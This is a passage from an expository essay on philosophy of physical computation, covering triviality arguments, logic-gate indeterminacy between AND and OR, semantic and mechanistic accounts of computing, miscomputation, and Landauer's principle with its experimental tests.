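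### Anderson and Piccinini's reply

Anderson and Piccinini had compared the view that everything computes everything with "pansculpturalism", the idea that a block of marble already is every statue a sculptor could carve from it. That idea would leave no difference between a surface someone imagines in the block and one someone has chiselled. Curtis-Trudel offered the cards as a better comparison, and they used his example in their reply.

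Anderson and Piccinini say that counting depends on a partition, which divides the whole of something into parts with nothing left over. A concept such as "card" isn't always enough to fix a partition. If a thousand cat statues are arranged in the shape of a cat, the concept "cat statue" gives both 1 and 1,000. They take this example from the philosopher Achille Varzi. But each partition has exactly one number of parts. Piccinini and two colleagues have proved that counts relative to a partition are objective measurements, in the technical sense of measurement theory. Different counts of the same pile are therefore compatible, and none of them is trivial. Anderson and Piccinini think Putnam's groupings are different because they capture nothing about how a system is built or how it changes.

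The point about partitions is a good one for the realist. A fact can be relative to a partition and still be objective, since nobody's opinion affects how many parts a given partition has. But Putnam's groups also partition everything the rock goes through in seven minutes, and relative to that partition it is a fact that the rock alternates. So the appeal to partitions doesn't separate good descriptions from bad ones. Anderson and Piccinini still need a reason to favour some partitions, and for that they return to their requirement about information.

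The remaining disagreement is narrower than the exchange suggests. Both sides think one system can have several computational descriptions, and both dismiss Putnam's description of a rock. Curtis-Trudel thinks it is true but useless, while Anderson and Piccinini deny that the rock implements the computation described. Curtis-Trudel would rather not draw a line between computing and not computing, since arguments over it may never end. Anderson and Piccinini ask what scientific work would go better if people stopped trying to draw it. He has no general answer, and some work would go worse, because someone who wants to know whether a newly studied organ computes at all can't begin by choosing the most helpful computation.

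### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Matthews and Dresner (2017), in *Measurement and Computational Skepticism*, use measurement in place of counting. They argue that reasoning like Putnam's and Searle's would also undermine the use of numbers to measure physical magnitudes. They consider that absurd and conclude that something must be wrong with the reasoning.

Three pans of water are at 30, 45 and 60 degrees Celsius. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts these temperatures to 86, 113 and 140 degrees Fahrenheit. The hottest pan's number is twice the coolest pan's in Celsius but about 1.63 times it in Fahrenheit, and neither ratio is a fact about the water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, an object at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The order of the pans and the equality of the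 two gaps are facts about the water, and they hold on both scales, with gaps of 15 and 15 in Celsius and 27 and 27 in Fahrenheit.

Putnam's mappings are like a thermometer scale written after the readings are taken. Suppose the last lottery draw was 41, 7 and 23, and someone writes 41 beside the mercury level for the coolest of three pans of water, 7 for the middle one and 23 for the hottest. The "temperatures" then match the lottery draw. Any list of numbers would work, provided no two pans are equally warm. This is no reason to doubt that water has a temperature. The lottery scale is useless because the order of its numbers and the gaps between them correspond to nothing in the pans.

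Swapping the labels on the motorised light switch leaves its rule unchanged, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves temperature unchanged. Heat flows from the hotter pan to the cooler one whichever scale we use, and likewise the left-hand angles lead to the right-hand ones whatever we call them. So the comparison with temperature, which is supposed to show that our choices are harmless, also gives the realist a fact that doesn't depend on those choices.

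But the cards and the thermometer each leave out part of the problem. When we count cards, we choose how to divide the pile, but after that the count can't be converted to other units, which is why measurement theorists call counting an absolute scale. When we measure temperature, the magnitude is already there, and we choose which numbers to give it. A computational description requires both kinds of choice.

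### Water and tables

In *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, Schweizer and Jablonski (2013) contrast water with tables, which helps explain Schweizer's claim that computation is a conventional kind. Water is a natural kind because its microstructure makes it water. It can also be objectively true that something is a table, but that depends on what people do with tables. Nothing in the arrangement of the matter under Schweizer's desktop computer makes it a table in itself. On this view, computing is like being a table. People can still get things wrong, and Schweizer and Jablonski say explicitly that interpretation isn't just caprice.

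This view sorts implementations into useful and idle ones, rather than true and false ones. A useful implementation runs automatically and reliably, handles many inputs, and helps people predict what the machine will do. People can set its starting state and detect its final one, and physical facts constrain what counts as input and output. Most importantly, nobody has fitted the mapping afterwards, as Putnam did, so people can learn something new from the output.

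Most of these tests concern the machine rather than its owner. A device that runs reliably on a thousand inputs does so whether or not anyone wants the outputs. Human purposes and technology matter mainly in the requirement that people can set the device and read it. If that is what usefulness means, a realist could accept nearly all the tests as signs that a system is computing.

Schweizer and Jablonski also argue that if a system has even two computational interpretations, there is no objective fact about which computation it is performing. The deck of cards is a counterexample to this form of argument. It is a fact about the pile that it is one pack, and also a fact that it is fifty-two cards. The argument works only if the two descriptions can't both be true, but descriptions relative to different groupings usually are compatible.

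Schweizer has a stronger argument from error. Suppose engineers build a device to add, and it gives the right sum 50,000 times, but a hidden mechanical fault makes it go wrong on some larger numbers. It could be adding with mistakes, or it could be correctly computing a slightly odd function that fits everything it does. Schweizer says no physical fact decides between these, because the device obeys physical laws either way, as even a desktop computer on fire does. He seems right about the word "mistake", which requires a standard that the device's current physics doesn't supply. But the physical facts still settle which outputs the device gives for which inputs, and an engineer who opens it may find the worn part that accounts for its behavior on the larger numbers.

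Schweizer denies that computation requires the right causes, even when a system follows the right steps by luck. In his *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Searle follows a program by hand, but tosses a coin before each step and obeys the rule only if it lands heads. If every toss lands heads, Searle gets the right answer, and Schweizer says he has carried out the computation. That is true for someone who wanted only that one answer. But a lucky run of heads can't explain how an animal finds its way home every evening, so the demand for reliability comes from what we are trying to explain. Whether the animal is reliable, though, doesn't depend on us.

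### Patterns that are there to find

Schweizer likens his view to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Schweizer regards such beliefs only as tools for calculation. Dennett is more of a realist in *Real Patterns* (1991). He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but people can locate correctly or incorrectly. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is exactly defined but useless.

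Dennett illustrates the middle position with pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then added noise. Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and listing the exceptions can take fewer. If the noise flipped 1 per cent of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 73 bits. At 10 per cent it needs about 420, and at 25 per cent about 730. At 50 per cent this method is no shorter than listing every dot, and the stripes are gone, even though the same program printed the picture. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

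By this test the light switch has a pattern and Putnam's rock doesn't. A million presses of the switch can be described as "alternating left and right, starting on the left". Describing the rock's run as ABABABA doesn't shorten the record, because the description needs a table of which complete physical states count as A, and that table is far longer than the record itself.

Dennett's test also allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Two observers may separate pattern from noise differently, each accepting some errors in return for a shorter description, and he thinks there may be no further fact about who is right. A realist can accept this, just as one can accept both counts of the cards, but it is harder to accept if the two patterns lead to different predictions, which Dennett allows. Millhouse (2021) wants a firmer realism and extends his preference for short programs to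 patterns. On his view, when a physical system realises a pattern well, a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it.

Neither test is specific to computation. A pendulum also alternates between left and right, and astronomers can compress centuries of planetary positions into a few equations.

### Why some descriptions work

Anyone who holds the instrumental view still has to explain why one description of a system regularly succeeds where others fail. Egan offers an explanation in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*. According to David Marr's theory of vision, part of the visual system detects edges by smoothing the pattern of light on the retina and calculating how quickly brightness changes across it. Egan holds that the mapping from firing neurons to this calculation picks out a real property, the causal organisation that lets the animal detect edges. The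 neural state that stands for an input causes the state that stands for the output.

Michael Kirchhoff argues that such models can't be literally true because they idealise, whereas real neurons are noisy. Schweizer similarly calls discrete states a convenient fiction, since the physical processes in a computer are continuous. Egan replies to Kirchhoff that every physical system is noisy, so his argument would show that laptops don't compute either. She prefers to say that the descriptions are approximately true and open to correction.

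Causal organisation explains why a description works, but it doesn't show that the thing described is a computation. The planets have causal organisation too. Schweizer and Jablonski ask which algorithm for Kepler's laws the Earth is carrying out, and in which formalism, and nothing about the Earth's motion suggests an answer.

A laptop sorting a list runs a particular algorithm. In Curtis-Trudel's example, a machine might use selection sort, which searches the whole remaining list for the smallest item each time, or mergesort, which sorts small pieces and combines them. Both give the same sorted list, but for 1,000 items selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and mergesort makes about 10,000. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the comparisons for selection sort and little more than doubles them for mergesort. Someone with a stopwatch could therefore gather evidence about which one the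 laptop is running, without knowing what anyone wanted the list for. A gerrymandered mapping might still describe the slow laptop as running mergesort, but it would need a new ad hoc adjustment for each longer list. The Earth shows no such signs of working through steps, because it doesn't slow down the way a computer does when calculating a planet's position to more decimal places.

Schweizer himself accepts that researchers can test a theory of what a biological system computes by doing the computation and then checking whether the system's physical states match. They choose which computation to try based on their interests, but whether it matches depends on the system.

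## A logic gate that is both AND and OR

Sometimes two computations match the same physical system equally well. The simplest example is a logic gate, a small circuit used in digital computers that takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. An AND gate returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate returns 1 if at least one input is 1. Almost everyone agrees that gates compute, so doubt about which function a gate computes doesn't depend on mappings like Putnam's.

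### Swapping the symbols

In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high. The table shows its behaviour in volts and then under each way of assigning the symbols to the voltages.

| Inputs | Output | High is 1, low is 0 | High is 0, low is 1 |
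|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Function** | | **AND** | **OR** |

An engineer who counts high voltages as 1 can use this gate as an AND gate, and a colleague who counts low voltages as 1 can use an identical gate as an OR gate. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950.

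Swapping the symbols doesn't always change the function. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is still a NOT gate after the swap, which is why the motorised light switch kept its rule when we exchanged its labels. Any circuit built entirely from components the swap leaves unchanged is also unchanged. But few functions have this property. It holds for four of the sixteen functions with two inputs, and for only one in 65,536 of those with five.

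The ambiguity extends beyond 0s and 1s. Papayannopoulos and colleagues consider a device that adds, returning 5 when given 2 and 3. If we relabel every quantity x as 2 to the power x, the inputs become 4 and 8, the output becomes 32, and the device multiplies. Slide rules rely on this. The user adds two lengths, but the scale is marked so that the total length shows the product.

### Moving the threshold

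Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device with three voltage bands: low (L, 0 to 3 volts), middle (M, 4 to 6) and high (H, 7 to 10). It outputs H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. To treat it as an ordinary two-symbol gate, someone has to decide whether M counts as 0 or 1.

| Inputs | Output | L and M are 0, H is 1 | L is 0, M and H are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
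| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Function** | | **AND** | **OR** |

Moving the threshold from 6.5 volts down to 3.5 changes M from 0 to 1. H is 1 and L is 0 in both columns, so the symbols haven't been swapped. The device's behaviour still limits how we can group the voltages. If we put L and H in one group and M in the other, two inputs from the L-and-H group sometimes give an output in that group (L, L → L) and sometimes don't (L, H → M), so the inputs' groups don't determine the output's group.

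Papayannopoulos and colleagues therefore treat the two ambiguities as different in kind. Swapping the symbols changes only the labelling, while moving the threshold changes the grouping. A second three-band device, which both they and Shagrir use, shows this more clearly than the first, because AND and OR are mirror images and can be turned into each other by swapping symbols. The second device emits H if exactly one input is H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. With the threshold at 6.5 volts it is an exclusive-or gate, which returns 1 when its inputs differ, and at 3.5 volts it is an OR gate. Swapping symbols cannot turn one into the other, because exclusive-or returns 1 in two of its four rows and OR returns 1 in three.

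Shagrir then gives the two devices the same pair of inputs. With the higher threshold, the pair adds two binary digits. If both inputs are 8 volts, the AND device emits H and the exclusive-or device emits M, which we read as 1 and 0, the binary numeral for two. With the lower threshold, we read the same outputs as 1 and 1, and the devices are two OR gates. He argues that engineers could build circuits of any size that compute different functions under the two thresholds.

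### Why testing the gate doesn't settle it

Searle's wall wasn't an exclusive-or gate because it gave the right output for one pair of inputs, which didn't show what it would do with the other three. These gates pass that test. Whichever symbols we use and wherever we put the threshold, each row of the resulting table correctly describes what the gate would do if given those inputs. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts doesn't rule out any of the tables either, because each input and output has its own wire.

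Anderson and Piccinini's condition on information seems to have more effect on the threshold. If the three-band device is an AND gate, we can infer from an output of L that both inputs were 0, but from an output of 0 only that they weren't both 1. Under the OR reading, we can infer from an output of H that both inputs were 1, but not from an output of 1. In both cases the voltage carries more information than the symbol. Read strictly, the condition therefore rules out both functions and allows only a table with three symbols, one for each band. That removes the ambiguity, but it also implies that the device doesn't compute AND for an engineer who has used it successfully as an AND gate for years. The condition also doesn't settle which function the two-band gate computes, because each band has its own symbol whichever way we assign them.

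### What the voltages represent

Shagrir thinks that meaning determines which function a device computes. On the semantic account, there is "no computation without representation", as the philosopher Jerry Fodor put it. Shagrir starts from the fact that the three-band device implements AND and OR at the same time, yet we would count it as an AND gate in one machine and an OR gate in another. The voltages can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both machines. He argues that the difference lies in what the voltages represent.

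Suppose the device is part of a fruit-sorting machine in which an output of H stands for oranges and an output of L or M stands for apples. Because L and M share a meaning, the device computes AND. In a machine where M and H both stand for oranges, the same device computes OR. If the voltages stood for red and green things instead, the computation would stay the same, because it depends only on which voltages share a meaning.

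Representation alone isn't enough for computing, since painters use representations without computing. Shagrir adds that the relation between a device's inputs and outputs must mirror a relation between the things they represent. His main example is a network in the brainstem that helps control the eyes. Its inputs represent how fast the eyes are turning and its outputs represent where they point. An eye that turns at 20 degrees a second for half a second moves 10 degrees, and the network likewise arrives at position by adding up speed over time.

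This makes computing depend on representation, which philosophers dispute at least as much as computing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three camps. Some philosophers hold that attributing meaning to brain states is only a helpful way to predict behaviour. Others hold that meaning is real and can be explained by facts that don't involve meaning. Still others hold that it is real but can't be explained that way. If the first camp is right, the semantic account becomes a version of the instrumental view. The encyclopedia also notes that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't seem to need representation.

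Shagrir himself makes the point about the first camp in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, part of a debate with Egan, who thinks the contents we attribute to mental states are a "gloss" on the computations and not part of them. He connects a two-band gate to an arm with a touch sensor on each side. The gate's output is high if either input is high, and low otherwise. In one version, a touch sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so touching either side moves it. In the other, a touch sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so it moves only when both sides are touched. We explain the arm's behaviour by OR in the first version and by AND in the second, though the gate is the same. Shagrir says the meanings of the voltages make the difference.

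In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal. Touching the sensor raises the voltage in one version and lowers it in the other, and nobody has to know what a voltage represents to discover that. She is right about the wiring, but it doesn't quite determine which symbols the voltages stand for. An arm that moves if something touches either side also stays still if nothing touches the left and nothing touches the right, which is an AND of absences. The two descriptions are equivalent, so choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The threshold matters more, because an arm that responds to M sometimes moves when an arm that ignores M stays still.

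### What the gate is for

Piccinini's mechanistic account is meant to explain computation without relying on representation. A mechanism is a set of parts organised so that together they produce some effect, and some mechanisms have a purpose. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, contrasts the beating of the heart, which is for pumping blood, with green eyes, which a mechanism produces but which aren't for anything. According to Piccinini, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose purpose is to process signals by a rule that depends only on differences within the signals, so that another material could carry out the same rule. A rock doesn't compute because its parts have no purpose. A stomach has a purpose, but it doesn't compute because what it does depends on the chemistry of food.

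Maley objects that the account counts too much as following a rule, because any regular connection between inputs, internal states and outputs will do. A lawn sprinkler meets this condition because the water pressure and the position of the nozzle determine where the water goes. The account must therefore rely mostly on the requirement that the rule could work in other materials to exclude systems that don't compute. Maley argues that under one reading of this requirement too many things compute, while under the other neurons don't. If so, the account has trouble distinguishing systems that compute from those that don't, even if it can identify which function a gate computes.

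To answer the second question, Piccinini looks at what the gate is connected to, such as the keyboard and display of a computer or the sense organs and muscles of an animal. If the three-band device drives an arm that moves only when the output is H, then L and M have the same effect and the device computes AND. How the arm responds is a causal fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

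Shagrir replies by looking at the arm more closely. Suppose M makes it move slightly and H makes it move a long way. If only the long movement counts, the device computes AND, but if any movement counts, it computes OR, so we have to choose a threshold for the arm as we did for the voltages. If we look further, we may find that a long movement reaches the large apples and a slight one reaches the small apples, and we have to choose again. Fresco et al., in *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*, go further outward and appeal to the system's function in its environment.

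This may not go on forever. If the arm belongs to an animal that needs to eat, and slight movements never reach any food, then slight movements belong with no movement because neither gets the animal fed. The semantic account also faces the same problem. Shagrir avoids it in his examples by stipulating that M stands for oranges, but a theory of what makes a voltage stand for oranges would have to explain why M belongs with H.

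He also imagines a conflict in which M and H both represent oranges but only H moves the arm. He argues that we would use OR to explain how the device tells oranges from apples, so meaning takes priority over function. But a defender of Piccinini can ask what makes M represent an orange if nothing treats it as one. If another component does treat M and H alike, the mechanistic account can also use that component, since it is part of the surroundings. The device would then compute OR for that component and AND for the arm, and the two descriptions wouldn't conflict.

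### One computation and two ways to use it

Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, and Coelho Mollo deny that there are several computations to select from. On their view, the three-band device performs only the computation in the table of L, M and H, though people can use it as an AND gate or an OR gate. The two-band gate likewise performs one computation, whichever function the engineer bought it for.

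Dewhurst identifies this computation with physical structure, including the voltages. So a gate that works between 0 and 10 volts computes something different from one that works between 50 and 100 volts, and an electrical AND gate can't compute the same function as one that runs on water. Fresco and colleagues find these consequences implausible. They also object that some AND gates and OR gates would compute the same function, but Dewhurst could reply that this is his point, since one gate can be both. Coelho Mollo avoids the problem with different materials by replacing the voltages with A, B and C, which can stand for any three states that are connected in the same way.

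Defining a computation only by such connections may not distinguish its symbols from one another. The light switch has two states, and its rule specifies only that each leads to the other. In *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022), Doherty and Dewhurst compare this with the square roots of −1, which mathematicians call i and −i. Swapping them throughout leaves arithmetic unchanged, yet they are two different numbers. They argue that consistent axioms can specify two things without letting us tell which is which, and that the same is true of 0 and 1.

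A bigger worry is that Dewhurst's and Coelho Mollo's view leaves out the mathematics. When someone types 7 + 5 into a calculator and sees 12, the obvious explanation is that it added the numbers. On their view, the calculator's computation is a pattern of changes between groups of voltages, and it counts as addition only because of what people take the groups to mean. That is tolerable for calculators, since people do supply the meanings, but it fits less well with theories like Marr's, which explains edge detection by a mathematical function that the visual system computes. Shagrir says that if such explanations didn't count as computational, the notion of computation would be "very limited in scope".

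He also thinks their view makes it too hard for two devices to compute the same thing. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and years later someone discovers that some of them have a third voltage band that their job never required. Shagrir thinks we would still say that all the sensors compute the same function, but Coelho Mollo has to say that those with three bands always computed something different. He accepts this, because a device with three bands can do more. But if a closer look showed that the device responds differently to 0–1 volts and 1.5–3 volts, its computation would turn out to be different again. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two systems ever compute the same thing. He suggests that experts can pick out the properties relevant to what they are explaining. Shagrir replies that if the full structure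 is the only computational property, the experts have nothing to choose from, and if coarser structures such as AND also count, the sensors can have computing AND in common. This seems a good objection when the question is where to put the threshold, but it has little force when the question is which symbol to use, because the full structure is the same either way.

### Accepting both

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf begin with the list of a system's physical inputs and outputs. An investigator has to discover this list and can't choose it at will, which rules out mappings like Putnam's. If we can label the list in two ways that aren't logically equivalent, it is indeterminate which function the system computes, and they don't try to select one.

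Fresco and colleagues apply this to a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. The neuron receives signals about how large the object looks and how fast its apparent size is growing. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues tested whether the neuron adds or multiplies these quantities, and found that addition didn't fit its firing rates. The neuron's input branches roughly convert the signals into logarithms, a central zone adds these together, and the zone where the neuron fires reverses the conversion. With inputs of 100 and 1,000, the logarithms 2 and 3 add up to 5, and reversing the conversion gives the product, 100,000. So the neuron as a whole multiplies, but Fresco and colleagues say that the central zone, taken alone, still both adds and multiplies, and that its neighbours "tap off" the multiplication. They speculate that brains may reuse the same circuit for different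 tasks by connecting it to different neighbours, though they offer no evidence that this happens.

Two claims are not always kept apart here. One is that there is no fact about which function the central zone computes. Copeland and Shagrir (2026) also describe the phenomenon this way in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*. The other is that the zone computes both functions, so both descriptions are true, as with the deck of cards. This second claim fits the locust better because it explains how different neighbours could draw on different functions.

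Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that the methods researchers use to choose between physical theories that fit the same data can also single out one computational description. In the locust, the measurements of the neighbouring zones made it possible to choose one.

### A gate that goes wrong

Suppose the three-band device wears out, so that it now emits M instead of H when both inputs are H, while the other eight rows stay the same. With the threshold at 6.5 volts, every output now counts as 0, so the device no longer works as an AND gate. Despite the same physical change, it still works as an OR gate with the threshold at 3.5 volts, because M still counts as 1.

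As with Schweizer's faulty adder, we need a reason to say that the device miscomputes rather than correctly computing a different function. If a system computes whatever function its behaviour matches, the worn AND gate now correctly computes a function that always returns 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection to both the causal and the semantic accounts and counts it in favour of the mechanistic account, on which the worn device fails to do what it is for. On Piccinini's version, as an engineer would also say, the device miscomputes when it is connected to an arm that needs H and works properly where M is enough.

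Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo also attribute functions to mechanisms, so they can call the worn device faulty. But if its function is to carry out the whole nine-row table, it miscomputes even for someone who uses it as an OR gate and has never had a wrong answer from it. Fresco and colleagues can say which functions the device computed before and after it wore out, but something else, such as a user or a neighbouring component, has to provide the standard that makes the change a fault.

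On the semantic account, the fault is that the output represents something false. The worn gate in the first fruit machine signals an apple when it should signal an orange. But a false output isn't always a miscomputation. If a stuck sensor sends the gate L instead of H, the gate may signal an apple when there is an orange, even though it has processed its inputs correctly. To tell these cases apart, the semantic account needs a standard for what the gate should do with its inputs. The obvious source of that standard is the gate's function, so the semantic account has to draw on the rival account here.

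*Miscomputing Individualistically* argues the opposite, that miscomputation is easy to explain if physical structure alone fixes what a system computes, and hard to explain if the environment matters. The worn device is a difficult case for that claim because its physical structure is the same for both users, but only one of them has a broken gate.

### A gate that nobody made

If computing is intrinsic, a lump of minerals in a meteorite that happened to be an exact physical copy of Shagrir's three-band device would have to compute whatever the original does.

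On Chalmers's account the lump does compute, since it implements both AND and OR, along with the full table of three bands. These facts are objective as well, because they don't depend on anyone's choice of threshold. Fresco and colleagues' list of physical inputs and outputs is the same for the lump as for the device, so the same functions are available in both. But their definition applies only to systems that already count as computing, so it doesn't determine whether the lump computes.

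If the lump gets no purpose from the way the meteorite works, it computes nothing on the mechanistic account, because nobody designed it and no process of selection or learning shaped it. So for Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, which computation a device performs may be intrinsic, but whether it computes at all is not. For Piccinini, neither is intrinsic. Computing can still be objective on the mechanistic account when the purpose comes from evolution, as it does in the locust. In a manufactured gate, the purpose comes from what designers and users want, so the computing is objective only in the weaker sense that later observers can be wrong about it.

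On Shagrir's account, the lump computes nothing because its voltages represent nothing. Whether computing is objective then depends on whether representation is. Shagrir hopes that all computational properties of minds and brains are independent of observers, and that every computing system has at least some properties of this kind. Colombo, in a review of *The Nature of Physical Computation*, questions both hopes. It is still an open question whether brains compute, and Shagrir grants that the data in ordinary computers represent things only because designers and users interpret them. A supporter of the semantic account who thinks evolution gives brain states their meanings can call a locust's computing objective, for much the same reason as Piccinini can.

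## Erasing one bit of memory

Logic gates give off heat, and many physicists believe that some of this heat comes from the logic itself, an idea that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1961. If they are right, a computation leaves a trace that anyone can measure, whatever the voltages stand for, and this would be very strong evidence for the realist. Landauer's principle concerns logically irreversible operations, whose output doesn't determine their input. Resetting a memory to 0 is the simplest example, because afterwards nobody can tell from the memory whether it held a 0 or a 1. According to the principle, losing one bit in this way releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693.

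### One particle and two wells

A tiny particle in a fluid can store one bit, even though the fluid's molecules constantly jostle it. Forces on the particle create two dips, or wells, with a barrier between them. The particle stands for 0 when it is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right. Entropy measures how widely a system's probability is spread over its possible states. If the particle is equally likely to be in either well, the memory has an entropy of k ln 2.

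To reset the memory, an experimenter lowers the barrier, tilts the landscape until the particle drifts into the left well, raises the barrier again and removes the tilt. The particle ends up on the left wherever it started, so the memory's entropy has fallen to zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the fluid must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which means taking in at least kT ln 2 of heat.

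At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a gigabyte at this rate would release about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. The same reasoning applies to logic gates. Four equally likely pairs of inputs to an AND gate hold two bits, while its output holds only 0.81 bits, because it is 0 three times out of four. An AND gate that overwrites its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A NOT gate loses no information, so the principle sets no minimum for it.

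### The bead experiment

A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe it in full in *Information and thermodynamics*. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, so it acted on the bead as two steady wells. At full laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have crossed it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the left, and then raised the barrier again.

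They started half the runs with the bead on the left and half with it on the right. Although they knew where it had started, they used the same procedure either way. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second, and the experimenters calculated the heat from its movements and the force of the water. They averaged a few hundred runs for each setting. The slower the erasure, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2.

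The bead ended on the left in at most about 95 per cent of runs, because it sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising. Imperfect erasure can release less heat than perfect erasure, with a minimum of about 0.49 kT at a 95 per cent success rate, compared with 0.69 kT for perfect erasure. Bérut and colleagues therefore also counted successes just before the barrier rose, when a strong enough push had moved the bead to the left in every run.

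*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) later used a trap that repeatedly adjusts the force on a particle so that it moves as if the wells were there. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews a test in which experimenters moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any known information. This released much less heat than kT ln 2, as the principle predicts for operations that lose no information.

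Another result complicates the claim that logic alone sets the minimum. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment with two unequal wells in which erasing a bit took less work than kT ln 2. To see how, suppose both wells have flat floors at the same height and the left one is four times as wide as the right. Half the time, the reset moves the particle from the narrow well to the wide one, which adds two bits of uncertainty about its exact position. The other half of the time, the particle is already in the wide well and the reset adds none. The average gain of one bit cancels the bit that the reset erases, so the minimum heat is zero. Resetting to the narrow well has a minimum of 2 kT ln 2, and the two minimums differ only because the wells have different widths.

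### Does the principle follow from physics?

The philosopher John Norton thinks supporters of Landauer's principle have never proved it. In *Hot Mess*, he traces many of the faults in their attempted proofs to a misuse of Boltzmann's formula, which relates entropy to the probability of a state. Norton says this probability depends on how the system moves. A bead locked in the left well never visits the right one, so on his view it doesn't gain thermal entropy just because we don't know which well it is in.

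A letter to Inference (2019) replies that the principle follows easily from basic physics and agrees with the experiments. The letter adds that if erasure took no work, a Szilard engine, a box containing a single molecule, could break the second law. Someone who finds out which half of the box the molecule is in can let it push a piston and gain up to kT ln 2 of work, but must erase the record of which half it was in before the next cycle. If that erasure took no work, the engine could turn heat from its surroundings into work indefinitely. *Landauer Defended* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2013) defends a proof along these lines against Norton.

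Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The physics of implementing logic*, object that this reasoning is circular. Physicists use Landauer's principle to explain why no device like the Szilard engine can beat the second law, so they can't also derive the principle from that law. The objection is fair against anyone trying to prove the second law from the mechanics of particles. It matters less here, because Hemmo and Shenker agree that the evidence for the second law is overwhelming, and someone who accepts the law on that evidence can use it to predict heat.

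Norton (2013) raises a more practical difficulty. Molecular-scale devices fluctuate, and suppressing the fluctuations creates far more entropy than k ln 2. The Lyon experimenters did not count the energy of their laser beam, which carried between 15 and 48 milliwatts. Each second it delivered roughly 10¹⁹ times the energy they were trying to detect. They were right to leave it out if the question is how much heat the erasure itself requires, but nobody could detect that heat by measuring the heat of the whole apparatus.

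### Speed, and inputs the machine isn't tuned for

Landauer's minimum applies to slow processes, and real computers are fast. Stochastic thermodynamics, the study of small, noisy systems far from equilibrium, can be used to calculate the extra entropy they release. Wolpert's *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) divides the entropy that a machine releases into three parts. The Landauer cost depends only on the logical operation and the probabilities of its inputs. The mismatch cost arises when those probabilities differ from the ones for which the hardware wastes least. The residual cost remains even when they match, and it is generally smaller when the machine runs slowly.

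As *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) explains, Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky found an exact formula for the mismatch cost. If the inputs have probabilities p, the hardware is best suited to probabilities q, and the operation f turns these into f(p) and f(q), the extra heat is

kT × [D(p‖q) − D(f(p)‖f(q))].

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a reset works best when 0 and 1 are equally likely, but 90 per cent of the bits it receives are 0. The Landauer cost is then only 0.33 kT, because such bits are fairly predictable. The first divergence is 0.37, and the second is zero, since every bit ends up as 0 in either case. The mismatch cost is therefore 0.37 kT. This brings the total to 0.69 kT, the same as for random bits, so the predictability of the inputs does not reduce the total.

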